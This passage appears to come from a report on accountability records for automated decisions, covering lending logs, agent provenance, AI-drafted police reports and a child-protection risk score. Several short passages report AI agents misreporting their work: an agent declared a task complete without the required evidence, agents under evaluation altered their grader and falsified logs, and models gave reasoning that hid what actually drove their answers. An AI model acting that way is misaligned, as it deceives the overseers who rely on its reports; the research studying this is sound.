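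In their proposal, systems could also act on these records while a decision is in progress. Software could stop someone's data from reaching a model unless that person had agreed to a fully automated decision, or raise an alarm if the data came from a very different source than the model's training data. Singh and colleagues do not report a working system. A common format would not have solved the problem in the SCHUFA case, where a company refused to share information.

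Data flows also leave out much of what managers decide. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) address this with a framework called "reviewability". They borrow from English administrative law, in which courts generally examine whether a public body followed a proper process, not whether it reached the right result. Under that law, a named decision-maker can take advice but cannot hand the whole decision to someone else. They adopt the idea that a decision begins long before the final choice and continues after it, but they do not want to impose public-law standards on private companies. The table lists their stages and steps, with examples for the fictitious lender.

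| Stage | Steps | Records the lender could keep |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Procurement, problem definition, impact assessment | Why it wanted a model, who approved it, who set the limits of 20 and 50 percent |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | Which past loans it used, what it left out, how often the model was wrong |
| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | The officer's training, the recommendation, the officer's decision and reason, the letter to the applicant |
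| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Who examined the decision later, what they found, what the lender told the applicant or regulator |

The early stages matter. In the NEH case, for example, a graph that began with ChatGPT's answers would have left out Fox's choice of question.

Cobbe and colleagues insist that organizations record what actually happens, because employees' daily practice often differs from the written procedure. But they advise against recording everything. Large archives are expensive and can expose private information, and investigators may miss the few documents that matter. Some organizations may hand over too much on purpose. Records should therefore be relevant, accurate, proportionate and understandable to the people who will use them. This advice is sensible but hard to follow because an organization has to guess what a future investigator will ask.

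### Logging and explanation under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act takes part of that choice away from lenders. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Both the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it, must keep the logs under their control for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The Act's definition of a provider, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also covers a company that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name. A lender that builds its own scoring model would therefore have both sets of duties.

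The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, the Act also requires logs to identify the people who verified the results. It has no similar rule for credit scoring, so a lender's logs may satisfy the Act and still contain little information about the officer.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses the output of certain high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring, to make a decision that seriously affects them. The deployer must explain the system's role in the process and the main elements of the decision. This explanation addresses who decided more directly than a log does, because the lender has to explain how the score affected the decision.

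Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law the EU published in July moved the date for credit scoring and other stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the new date covers both providers and deployers. In the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lawmakers blame the postponement on late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight.

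*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the delay covers the sections of the Act that classify high-risk systems and set the duties of their providers and deployers. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems. Because the classification rules now start in December 2027, a refused borrower probably can't use that right before then. In the meantime, the GDPR and the two court rulings matter more.

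Some scoring systems may be exempt for longer. According to Cuatrecasas, a provider that lawfully puts a type of system on the market before the new date can keep supplying that type without the new obligations until it significantly changes the design.

### How staff respond to record-keeping

More logging also affects the people whose work is logged. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, presented at the 2025 AIES conference on AI and ethics) surveyed 100 professionals in 21 countries who managed, built or used algorithmic systems. It builds on Philip Agre's idea from the 1990s that organizations rearrange work so that computers can track it. The paper calls the result "accountability capture" when the tracking is meant to hold someone to account.

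Of the respondents' organizations, 87 percent already recorded information about their systems automatically. Of the 100 people asked whether this record-keeping had changed their organization, 58 said yes, and 50 of those 58 considered the changes positive. Some reported more careful documentation and better compliance with rules.

Others described unwanted effects. Twenty-three respondents said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. Some staff became less active or "depressed and less focused", and one respondent mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". Forty-seven percent said their organizations also used the records to monitor or improve staff performance. Records kept so that outsiders can examine a system can therefore become a way to watch employees. Only 18 percent of respondents worried that someone might reuse the data for another purpose.

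Chappidi and colleagues recruited the survey's participants through an online platform, and most had five years' experience or less. Participants described their own workplaces, and nobody checked their accounts against records. The percentages do not show how common these effects are across all organizations.

Still, one account bears on whether an investigator can trust a provenance graph. A respondent described employees who changed large amounts of data to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit. Similarly, if a lender judged its loan officers by how long their reviews took, the recorded times would probably rise whether or not the officers read more of the file.

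## Decision records for AI agents: a 3D-printing lab and office workflows

The model in the loan study made one prediction at a fixed point, and the lender had already decided what would happen next. A language-model agent chooses many of the intermediate steps, such as which documents to read, which tool to run and when the work is finished. A log showing that task B followed task A does not explain why the agent chose B over C. In *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, Alnasir (2026) therefore asks for a record of at least the model version, the input, the rule or threshold behind the choice, and the branch that followed.

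### A metal part, layer by layer

Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, extend the PROV vocabulary to cover these choices. Their example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US, where researchers are developing a system that lets an agent steer the print. The same cycle repeats for every layer:

1. Sensors on the printer collect data about the layer.
2. A physics model on a supercomputer predicts the consequences of different choices for the layers to come.
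3. An analysis program scores each option.
4. The agent sends the scores, its previous decisions and the users' guidance to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and uses the response to pick an option.

The choice for layer 2 then becomes part of the input for layer 3. A print can have thousands of layers, so one mistake can affect many later layers.

An ordinary provenance graph could already hold the sensor data, the predictions and the scores. PROV-AGENT adds the agent, each tool it runs and each call to the language model, including the prompt, the response and the model's name, provider and settings.

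If layer 2 comes out badly, an investigator can start at the agent's decision for that layer and follow the links back through the tool, the model's response, the scores and the physics results to the sensor readings. If a reading was wrong, the error began there. If the readings and scores were correct but the language model misinterpreted them, the error began with the model. The investigator can also follow the links forward to find every later layer that relied on the bad decision.

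The same records could help show who controls the print. If the agent always takes the highest-scoring option, the people who wrote the scoring program have most of the authority and the language model contributes little. Souza and colleagues do not report how the agent's choices compare with the scores. The live link between the sensors and the simulation was still under development, and they demonstrated the queries on a workflow that imitates the printer's, not on a defective part.

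### The right action under the wrong rule

A bad layer may at least show up in the finished part. In an office, an agent can take the right action while relying on a draft policy or an expired waiver, and nobody could tell from the result. Salas (2026), in *Correct Is Not Governed*, therefore separates correct work from "governed" work, which needs three kinds of provenance:

- Decision provenance identifies the rules and facts that justified an action, as distinct from documents the agent merely retrieved.
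- Execution provenance links each task to evidence of completion that someone other than the agent can check.
- Change provenance records which decisions and tasks depend on a rule, so that staff know what to redo when the rule changes.

Salas built a software layer called MATRIX that keeps these records. The agent still interprets documents and proposes actions, while MATRIX applies fixed rules about what may proceed.

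The first test used five scenarios and 13 invented company records, including drafts, expired waivers and research notes, which a simple agent was told to reject. The agent searched the records, chose an action and cited a record as its authority. Over three runs of each scenario, it chose the expected action all 15 times. But in the six runs of the two scenarios where no policy applied, it cited a record with no authority over the case. For a high-impact biometric proposal, for example, it cited a research note. The agent may have supplied citations only because the task asked for them.

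With MATRIX, a separate model call first judged which records applied. One version made this call only for cases that the planning step had flagged, and it produced no unsupported citations. Another made the call every time and wrongly relied on an irrelevant exception in two runs. These versions used 21 and 26 model calls, compared with 15 for the simple agent, and Salas concedes that the extra calls may explain part of the improvement.

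In the second test, the agent had to complete six tasks to approve a new vendor. It reviewed its own plan, which was correct, but then declared everything finished although one task, concerning the vendor's data-processing agreement, lacked the required evidence. MATRIX rejected the claim, kept the failed attempt on record, requested the missing evidence and closed the case only after checking it. In the third test, a privacy rule changed after the agent had completed the six tasks. The comparison system safely repeated all six, while MATRIX repeated only the one that depended on the rule.

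| Measure | Without MATRIX | With MATRIX |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with no unsupported citation, of 15 | 9 | 15 or 13, depending on the version |
| Vendor approvals finished with valid evidence, of 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Tasks repeated after the rule change, over 3 runs | 18 | 3 |

Salas wrote these scenarios, and the repeated runs are not independent cases. In the vendor test, the model also ran at a setting that removes most randomness, so three runs provide little more information than one.

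MATRIX can block a decision when a required type of document is missing. On Salas's own cases, it stopped all 12 runs with missing documents, none of which the model had proposed to escalate, and let through all 120 with complete files. It did worse on 30 new files that Salas had separate AI agents write and review without seeing the rule. It blocked all 23 incomplete files, but also all seven complete ones.

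Salas presents this as proof that software can faithfully enforce a wrong rule. Whoever sets the gate has real authority, as with the lender's limits for automatic decisions. The gate's definition of "complete" would have stopped every case, whatever the agent or its supervisor thought.

### Joining technical logs to approvals

MATRIX follows a piece of work from start to finish. An investigator may also need to know who deployed the agent and who later changed its instructions. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose AI assistant answers mortgage questions while loan officers keep formal authority over lending. A customer follows the assistant's advice, and the bank's underwriters later find the recommended mortgage unsuitable. The bank must find out which model and prompt were in use on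 the day of the advice and who had approved them, but this information is scattered across emails, configuration files and software logs.

Their audit trail puts these facts in one sequence. Software records technical events, such as a new model version or a changed prompt. People record approvals, waivers of normal controls, and attestations (formal statements, for example that testing was complete). Each entry made by a person names who is responsible and gives a reason, a scope and any conditions. An organization could require a recorded approval before a new version goes live.

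To reveal tampering, the system gives each entry a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the entry's content and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone edits an old entry, the fingerprints no longer match. Someone who controlled the whole file could recompute them all, so Ojewale and colleagues suggest adding digital signatures or recording fingerprints with an outside timestamping service. They have built a small open-source version, but the bank is hypothetical and they have not tested whether investigators reach better conclusions with the trail.

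A hash shows that a log entry has not changed since it was written, but the entry may have been false when it was written. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) therefore requires a separate monitoring system, not the agent, to write the log. It cites a July 2026 case in which agents under evaluation altered the program that graded them and falsified their activity logs. An agent that logs truthfully can still crash after acting but before logging the action. *Janus* (2026) addresses this by holding an action, such as a payment, until the decision that permits it is safely recorded.

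### Responsibility as a calculation

Some researchers want such records to yield a numerical share of responsibility. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, call this "computable responsibility". They have in mind harms that arise when components from several companies interact, although each component passed its own safety review. They begin with each party's causal contribution:

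**contribution = probability of the harm as things happened − probability of the harm with that party's decisions neutralized**

A party's share of responsibility is proportional to its contribution, but only if it should reasonably have foreseen the harm. Suppose an agent's run had a 0.6 chance of causing harm. Neutralizing a tool developer's choices would cut this by 0.4, and neutralizing the platform operator's choices would cut it by 0.2. These reductions are their contributions, so if both should reasonably have foreseen the harm, the developer bears twice the operator's share. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, for example through certification, but the formula does not determine how large that remainder should be.

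The probabilities are hard to estimate. Hu and colleagues call the contribution a "theoretical anchor" that investigators would have to approximate, for instance by replaying a run with one component removed. Their own experiments estimate whether an agent's run is heading for failure, which is easier. In web-browsing tasks, a misdirected search carried a failure risk of 0.51 and typically appeared a quarter of the way through. The monitor only detected this pattern. The researchers themselves attributed it to a tool developer who failed to set limits on searches.

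Hu and colleagues expect people with different values to dispute any division of responsibility, so they say organizations should record how heavily they weigh considerations such as law and professional standards. Others could then see and challenge the weights. That would help, though a precise share of responsibility could still hide how uncertain the underlying probabilities are.

### The minimum fields

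The proposals differ in ambition but call for recording much of the same information. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, give a sample record from an agent that investigates database faults. The record identifies the support ticket that started the work, the on-call team that delegated it, the agent's permission to read monitoring data, and the versions of the model and prompt. For security-critical actions, a standard from OWASP, a software security organization, requires a record of the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome. *Agentic process evidence* (2026), which quotes that standard, notes that the EU AI Act does not specify a log for an agent's session.

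*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds an entry for every handoff between agents, and *Who Can Say No?* adds the person who could have overruled the result. The latter also recommends that every agent have a named owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date, because an agent can keep running long after the person who set it up has left. The table combines these fields and applies them to the clinic's laptop order, with invented details.

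| Question | Minimum record | Laptop order |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave the instruction? | The person or event that started the agent, and each handoff | An administrator asked for forty laptops; the purchasing agent passed the search to a second agent |
| Under what authority? | The agent's owner, permissions and expiry date, and the rule in force | The agent may draft orders under the current purchasing policy until June |
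| From which source? | The documents and data used, the options rejected, the model and prompt versions | Thirty quotes, including the 27 that the agent left out |
| Approved by whom? | The approver, the time, what she saw and changed, who else could have refused | The head of finance saw three quotes and switched supplier |
| With what effect? | The exact action, its result and how to reverse it | The order as sent, the supplier's confirmation and the cancellation deadline |

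The approval row deserves the most detail. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) includes a demonstration record in which software scores possible causes of an equipment fault. At first, a faulty sensor scored 0.91 and a faulty damper linkage scored 0.84. A reviewer rejected one argument for the sensor and added one against it, that replacing the sensor had not fixed the fault. The sensor's score fell to −1.02, and the reviewer authorized the linkage label. The scores from before and after the review let an investigator see that the reviewer changed the outcome.

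### Stated reasons as evidence

The table has no row for the agent's reasons because the reasons an agent gives may not be what drove its choice. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing one detail of an application and running the model again. In 2,500 invented loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when the application said they belonged to a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair, the model called an applicant's debt an insurmountable concern in one version and said good credit outweighed it in the other, and either explanation would have looked reasonable in a file.

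The problem may be worse for office agents, which get much of their information through tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models hints about a user's views, such as their politics, either in the user's message or in material returned by a tool, such as emails or personal notes. They checked whether the models acknowledged in their written reasoning that they had tailored the answer to those views. Every model tailored answers without acknowledging it more often when the hint came through a tool, by 3 to 21 percentage points. Instructing the models to attribute information to its source widened the gap on four models and narrowed it on seven. On four of those seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about hints in the user's message.

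Vispute and Kadam accept that the reasons in their record are the agent's own account. They compare them to doctors' case notes and judges' opinions, which are also self-reported but still useful for review. The comparison is imperfect because a lawyer can question a doctor under oath, as the grantees' lawyers questioned the DOGE officials. More practically, they check the account against tool calls that separate software captures. In one example, an agent reported searching the Montreal region when its request had specified Ashburn. This check can expose a false report of an action but not a false account of a motive. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of AI hiring systems, similarly finds that auditors can check whether an assessment agrees with the résumé, but that this does not establish what happened inside the model.

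So the inputs are more useful to an investigator than the explanation. With the exact prompt, documents and model version, she can change one detail and rerun the case, as the lender could for application 48. She may need many runs if the answers vary, and she can do this only while the vendor still offers that version.

### Too many records, and too much in them

Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that a busy system can produce millions of records. They call for tools that summarize the trail and flag anomalies or policy breaches, but their prototype offers only integrity checks and simple filters. Vispute and Kadam address the problem by storing each step in standard fields, so that a manager can check how often experts disagree with the agent when it reports low confidence. This makes a large archive searchable, as does process mining. Hu and colleagues respond to a related complaint that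 record-keeping costs too much and slows adoption. They argue that the real obstacle is lack of trust, but they cite research on public acceptance of self-driving cars, which does not show that anyone will read an office agent's logs.

Detailed records also expose customers, whose details appear in prompts, and staff, whose edits and response times become visible to managers. Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording metadata instead of full text where possible, redacting personal details, and logging who opens the logs. They also say a trail should not become an excuse for watching workers, though respondents to Chappidi and colleagues' survey reported that this already happens. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes showing different readers different parts of the record. An auditor would see permissions and overrides, while a person affected by an action would see only that action,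 its claimed basis, the provider responsible and how to seek a remedy.

Here, privacy conflicts with the need to rerun a case. A hash can prove that nobody altered a prompt, but an investigator cannot recover the prompt from it. As a compromise, Ojewale and colleagues keep hashes and redacted summaries in the main trail, with pointers to fuller logs under stricter access. The organization must then decide who may open the fuller logs and keep them for as long as someone might contest the decision.

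## Police reports drafted by AI and the laws on keeping the first draft

Police departments in the US already have to decide which AI drafts to keep, though California has settled this by law for departments in the state. Much of the debate is about Draft One, a product of Axon, the world's largest maker of police body cameras. Draft One turns the audio from an officer's camera into the narrative part of an incident report, which the officer edits and signs. Prosecutors rely on these reports when deciding whether to charge someone, so a phrase in the draft can influence that decision weeks later.

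### From the camera to the signature

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the workflow:

1. The officer stops recording. The audio uploads automatically and software transcribes it. Draft One does not analyze the video.
2. The officer picks the recordings to use, enters the type of incident, the level of the charge and whether there was an arrest, and chooses a length.
3. Draft One suggests details that the transcript may lack. The officer can type or dictate facts, which the system works into the draft.
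4. The officer previews the draft, then asks for a shorter or longer one, discards it, or inserts it into the report.
5. The officer edits the text. Where the audio lacked something, the draft contains a bracketed prompt that the officer has to remove before submitting.
6. The officer types their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report, that it matches their recollection, and that they are willing to testify to its accuracy.

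By default, Draft One does not write about felonies or arrests, but a department can lift that restriction. The department can also require officers to change at least 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent of the words. An optional setting inserts absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of highly trained squirrels, and blocks the report until the officer deletes them.

| Material | What the system keeps |
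|---|---|
| Facts the officer typed or dictated before drafting | Nothing except a log entry that the officer added some |
| The AI's original draft | Nothing until December 2025; since then, the full text if the department turns this on |
| Versions between the draft and the final report | Nothing |
| The request for a draft | The officer's name, the recordings used, the incident type and charge level |
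| The signature | The officer's name and the full statement they signed |

### Time saved and quality

Departments buy Draft One mainly to save time. Axon claims that it halves the time needed to write a report, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026), which covers short-staffed departments in Michigan. An earlier Axon testimonial, from Fort Collins, Colorado, put the saving at 82 percent. That figure came from officers' own estimates, as the criminologist Ian Adams pointed out in Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?*

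Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No Man's Hand*, tested the claim that Draft One halves report-writing time at the police department in Manchester, New Hampshire. They randomly assigned 42 officers to use Draft One and 43 to write as usual, then used the department's records system to measure the time between opening and submitting each report. Across 755 reports, the AI group averaged about 30 minutes less, but the standard error was 40 minutes because some reports stayed open for very long periods. When the researchers dropped the longest 5 percent, the AI group took about three minutes more, with a margin of error from roughly four minutes faster to ten minutes slower. That range is hard to reconcile with a halving. A comparison of 6,084 reports over a full year also found no significant effect.

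Draft One may still have sped up writing the narrative. Officers also have to enter data on every person and piece of property involved, and many already used templates for common incidents. The trial covered one department and the 2024 version of the product. Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025) reports that Anchorage, Alaska, ran its own three-month trial and decided not to keep Draft One.

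Officers estimate much larger time savings than the timestamps show. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), written by the developers of a similar system, reports that users believed they saved about 22 minutes per report, or 42 percent. In the developers' blind comparison of 113 pairs of reports, experts scored the AI-assisted reports higher on terminology, at 4.20 against 3.97.

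A later experiment by Adams and other researchers was less favorable to AI. They gave 80 reports from a randomized trial to 92 experienced police supervisors, who did not know which ones had involved AI. The supervisors saw no overall difference in quality but rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy. The evidence for lower accuracy is modest, since accuracy was one of several measures and the result was only just significant (p = 0.038). When the supervisors guessed which reports had used AI, they did no better than chance.

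The supervisors approved about 22 percent of the reports in each group, even though they rated the AI-assisted reports less complete. With a rate that low, they clearly weren't approving reports automatically. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, reads the study as evidence that AI writing does not fool experienced supervisors. But the equal approval rates suggest that whatever the supervisors noticed did not affect which reports they approved.

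### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's investigation

If supervisors cannot recognize AI text by reading it, they need a record of what the AI wrote. In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published an investigation based on police reports, emails, contracts and software settings obtained from departments. It found that nobody could usually tell which parts of a report Draft One wrote and which the officer wrote.

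Some police agencies had difficulty even finding the reports. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not produce a list of reports written with Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months because it required each report to include a sentence disclosing the use of AI and could search for those words. When the police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to answer a journalist's request, an Axon representative told them that the company tracked such reports internally, then exported the data for them.

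Axon had already publicly defended its decision not to keep first drafts. One of its product managers told a roundtable that "we don't store the original draft and that's by design", because the company wanted to avoid creating "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. The defence in a criminal case may be entitled to see such records. Another Axon executive argued that officers who use a word processor do not have to save every version either.

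EFF answered that a word processor's drafts have one author, while Draft One's have two. This seems right, because the officer will testify and can be asked about sentences he or she discarded, but nobody can cross-examine Draft One about text it generated.

Axon has since added a feature, planned for December 2025, that lets US departments keep the original draft. Axon says it did this to support new legislation. The setting is off by default and saves only the unedited text that the officer previewed. The 2026 guide also describes a department-wide report on Draft One use, which EFF had looked for in the earlier documentation and not found.

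### What the first draft can prove

Suppose a report contains the phrase "the subject made a threatening gesture", an example EFF uses, but the video shows no such gesture. The officer testifies that the AI wrote the phrase and that they missed it. The video cannot show who wrote the phrase, but the original AI draft can. If the phrase is in the draft, the officer was careless but told the truth about where it came from. If it is not, the officer added it and gave a false explanation under oath.

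Regenerating the draft later would not settle the matter, because the facts the officer typed in beforehand are gone. Axon originally designed Draft One not to leave the kind of record that Fox's spreadsheet provided in the humanities case.

The draft may matter most in cases that never reach trial. According to Adams and colleagues, the legal scholar Andrew Ferguson, who wrote *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, is concerned that these reports could have an outsized influence on plea bargains and on sentences for minor offences. In those cases, a defence lawyer may never get to question the officer.

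From a saved draft, an investigator can reliably tell what the officer changed afterwards, but not where each fact came from. If the officer typed "he raised his fist at me" before asking for the draft, Draft One would work that into its text, and it would look like the AI's account. The investigator can check a doubtful phrase against the transcript, but if the transcript doesn't support it, either the officer supplied it or the AI invented it. The log records only whether the officer had added anything at all.

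### California and Utah

California's governor signed Senate Bill 524 on 10 October 2025, as Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* reported. The law, now *Penal Code section 13663*, took effect on 1 January 2026. Utah had required a disclaimer since 7 May 2025 under its Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or SB 180, although Police1 described California as the first state to require police to disclose AI drafting.

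| | California | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Systems that draft narratives from camera recordings or an officer's dictated report | Any generative AI used for a police report or other police record |
| Notice | Names each AI program and states that AI wrote the report "either fully or in part" | States that the report contains AI-generated content |
| Signature | The officer verifies that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct | The author certifies that they read and reviewed it for accuracy |
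| First draft | The agency keeps it as long as the final report | No duty |
| Audit trail | Identifies who used the AI and which footage it used; kept as long as the final report | No duty |
| Agency policy | Must require the notice and signature | Must also list the permitted tools and uses, stress review and mention possible discipline |

California also restricts what vendors may do with police data, but they may access it to fix or improve their systems. Under the law, an AI draft is not an officer's statement, which makes it harder for the defence to treat an error the officer corrected as something the officer once said.

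Utah's law covers more kinds of AI than California's. An officer in Utah who pastes typed notes into a general chatbot must disclose it, but California's definition may not cover that case. California's retention rule is more useful to an investigator, although legislators narrowed it. An earlier version (California Legislature, 2025) would have required agencies to keep every draft and the software to keep every change the officer made. Under the final law, an officer could generate three drafts, choose the one that sounds worst for the suspect, and leave only the first on file. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) raises a similar concern about witness statements, where many rounds of drafting might suggest that police influenced the witness's account.

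Most of what is known about compliance in 2026 concerns software settings and written policies. When California passed its law, EFF noted that Draft One then kept no record of who wrote what, so either Axon would have to change it or officers would have to save drafts themselves. A California department can now comply by turning on draft retention, but if it keeps reports longer than footage, it must also avoid a setting that deletes drafts along with the footage. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* repeats the state's requirements almost line by line, which shows that a very large agency has adopted the rules but not how often its deputies follow them. Section 13663 sets no penalty and does not require courts to reject a report whose draft is missing, so enforcement may depend on defence lawyers asking for the draft.

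The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), or SB 205, proposed a different kind of transparency by requiring police departments to publish which safeguards their AI tools offered, including minimum editing requirements and planted errors, and whether officers could turn them off. The Senate passed the bill 28–0, but the House killed it on 6 March, according to the bill history in FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026).

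Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, avoided the problem by refusing to accept any police narrative written with AI assistance.

### Measuring the AI's share of a report

A department that has both the first draft and the final report can count how much of the AI's text survived:

**share of the draft kept = surviving draft words ÷ words in the draft**

Suppose Draft One writes 400 words about a struggle during a traffic stop, and the officer replaces 20 of them, keeping 95 percent of the draft. Most of the edits correct a street name, a car model and some clumsy phrasing, but one changes "he reached for my holster" to "he grabbed my holster". The prosecutor might charge the man with trying to take an officer's gun because of that edit. The charge would then depend on the officer's wording, even though the officer wrote only 5 percent of the report.

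The percentage also depends on whether the AI's remaining words are counted as a share of the draft or of the final report. If the officer then adds 100 words about things the microphone missed, the final report has 500 words and 76 percent of them come from the AI, although 95 percent of the draft is still there.

| Edit to the 400-word draft | Draft words kept | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Reached" becomes "grabbed" | 99.75% | A more serious charge |
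| The officer deletes "not" from "he did not agree to a search" | 99.75% | An unlawful search looks lawful |
| The officer swaps "I drew my gun" and "he reached for his waistband" | 100%, if order is ignored | The officer's reaction becomes the provocation, or the reverse |
| The officer checks every line against the video and finds nothing wrong | 100% | None |
| The officer signs without reading | 100% | Any error in the draft stays |

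Text overlap can still show which officers never change anything and where the others made edits. But it cannot show whether an edit was important or true, or whether anyone read the unchanged text. It also misses whatever the draft left out, which is a serious gap because the drafting system works from sound alone. A reviewer would have to watch the video to judge the change to "grabbed".

Axon's minimum-change setting has the same weaknesses. The officer who replaced 20 words of 400 has changed 5 percent and would fail even the lowest threshold. Axon counts moved and deleted words as changes, so the officer could pass by also deleting a harmless 20-word sentence. Axon is building a way for Draft One to learn each department's style rules so that officers have less to edit. If that works, officers will keep a larger share of the text even if they read it just as carefully.

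A better measure would count factual claims instead of words. A reviewer could list each claim in the final report that bears on the charge, then note whether it was in the draft and whether the recording supports it. This takes much longer, so a department might do it only for a sample of reports and for those the defence disputes.

### How much people edit, and what they remember

Draft One discarded its drafts for more than a year and a half after its launch, so researchers had little material for studying officers' edits. The Manchester trial measured only time. Evidence from other kinds of work suggests that people may change AI drafts very little. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), participants tested generative AI systems and reported the problems they found, and they could use an AI tool to draft the reports. They submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports without editing them.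 Those reports were only about 50 words long and nobody's liberty depended on them, so police officers may well be more careful.

People who edit AI drafts can still miss errors. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026) asked 30 beginners to write audio descriptions of videos for blind viewers, both from scratch and from AI drafts. Participants deleted and rewrote more when the drafts were poor, so a high edit rate may reflect a bad draft more than a diligent editor. The drafts' wording also influenced the changes participants made, and some subtle inaccuracies remained.

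An AI-generated draft may affect what a police officer, who is also a witness, remembers of an incident. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident and tested how an AI-generated report affected their memory of it. They found that errors in such a report can distort memory of the incident, and that actively reviewing the report only partly protects against this. The participants read about the incident rather than living through it, so an officer's memory may be more resistant.

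If the effect carries over, it weakens the statement that officers sign. An officer could sincerely confirm that a report matches their recollection after the draft has altered that recollection, and comparing the draft with the final report would show no edit. The effect also makes planted errors harder to design. An officer can spot trained squirrels while skimming, but a plausible error, such as the wrong hand or the wrong street, might stay in the officer's memory after they delete it from the report.

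An officer could avoid much of this by recording their own account before seeing the AI's. Draft One already gives officers the option to dictate an account in step 3, but then discards it.

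## Child-protection calls: how a risk score sets the agenda

Police officers who use Draft One normally read the AI's account before writing their own, but child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, record the details of a call before they see its risk score. A call screener listens to a teacher, neighbour or relative who is worried about a child, enters the details in a case system, and then requests a score from 1 to 20. Staff then either "screen in" the call, which sends an investigator to the family, or "screen out" the call.

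The score comes from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that the county introduced in August 2016. The tool affects decisions because the county attached defaults to certain scores and made it harder for staff to depart from those defaults. It does not draft anything or close cases itself.

### Who sees the score and what it triggers

The county used the first version until November 2018. It drew on more than 100 facts about each child and family, including past welfare cases, jail bookings and use of public mental health services. One model estimated the chance that a judge would remove the child from home within two years if the county investigated. Another estimated the chance of a further call about the child if the county did not investigate. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) explains that screeners and their supervisors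 see only the highest score on a referral (the file for one call). If one child scores 12 and a sibling scores 16, they see 16. They must generate the score before making a final decision and cannot alter it, though they can report one that looks wrong.

Showing the highest score tends to raise the result for large families. Each point on the scale covers about 5 percent of the children in the data behind the tool, so about 15 percent score 18 or more on a given model. If three siblings' scores were unrelated, the chance that at least one reached 18 would be 1 − 0.85³, or about 39 percent. The real effect is smaller because siblings share much of their family history.

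In the first version, a score of 18 or more for removal from home triggered what the county called a "mandatory screen-in", but a screener could still screen out the call with a supervisor's approval. The department's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff followed this default in 61 percent of such referrals between December 2016 and November 2018.

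The county now has defaults for both screening calls in and screening them out (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). The table shows these defaults and the calls that the score does not influence.

| Type of call | Default | Who can depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged abuse, such as sexual abuse | Investigation, under state law | Nobody at the call centre |
| Other concern, high-risk score | Investigation | A supervisor |
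| Other concern, score of 1 to 12, every child aged seven or older | No investigation | A supervisor |
| Other concern, any other score | None | Staff decide |
| Other concern, too little data for a score | None | Staff decide |

In 2017, 11,751 of the 15,768 referrals were for "other concerns", such as possible neglect. The county says supervisors "regularly" override the defaults. In late October 2026, the county still described the tool as in use on its web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*.

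Mistakes are easier to find under the high-score default than under the low-score default. An investigator who visits a family because of a high score may discover that the score was wrong. If staff accept the default on a low score, nobody visits, and the county may learn of a mistake only when someone calls again or a child is hurt.

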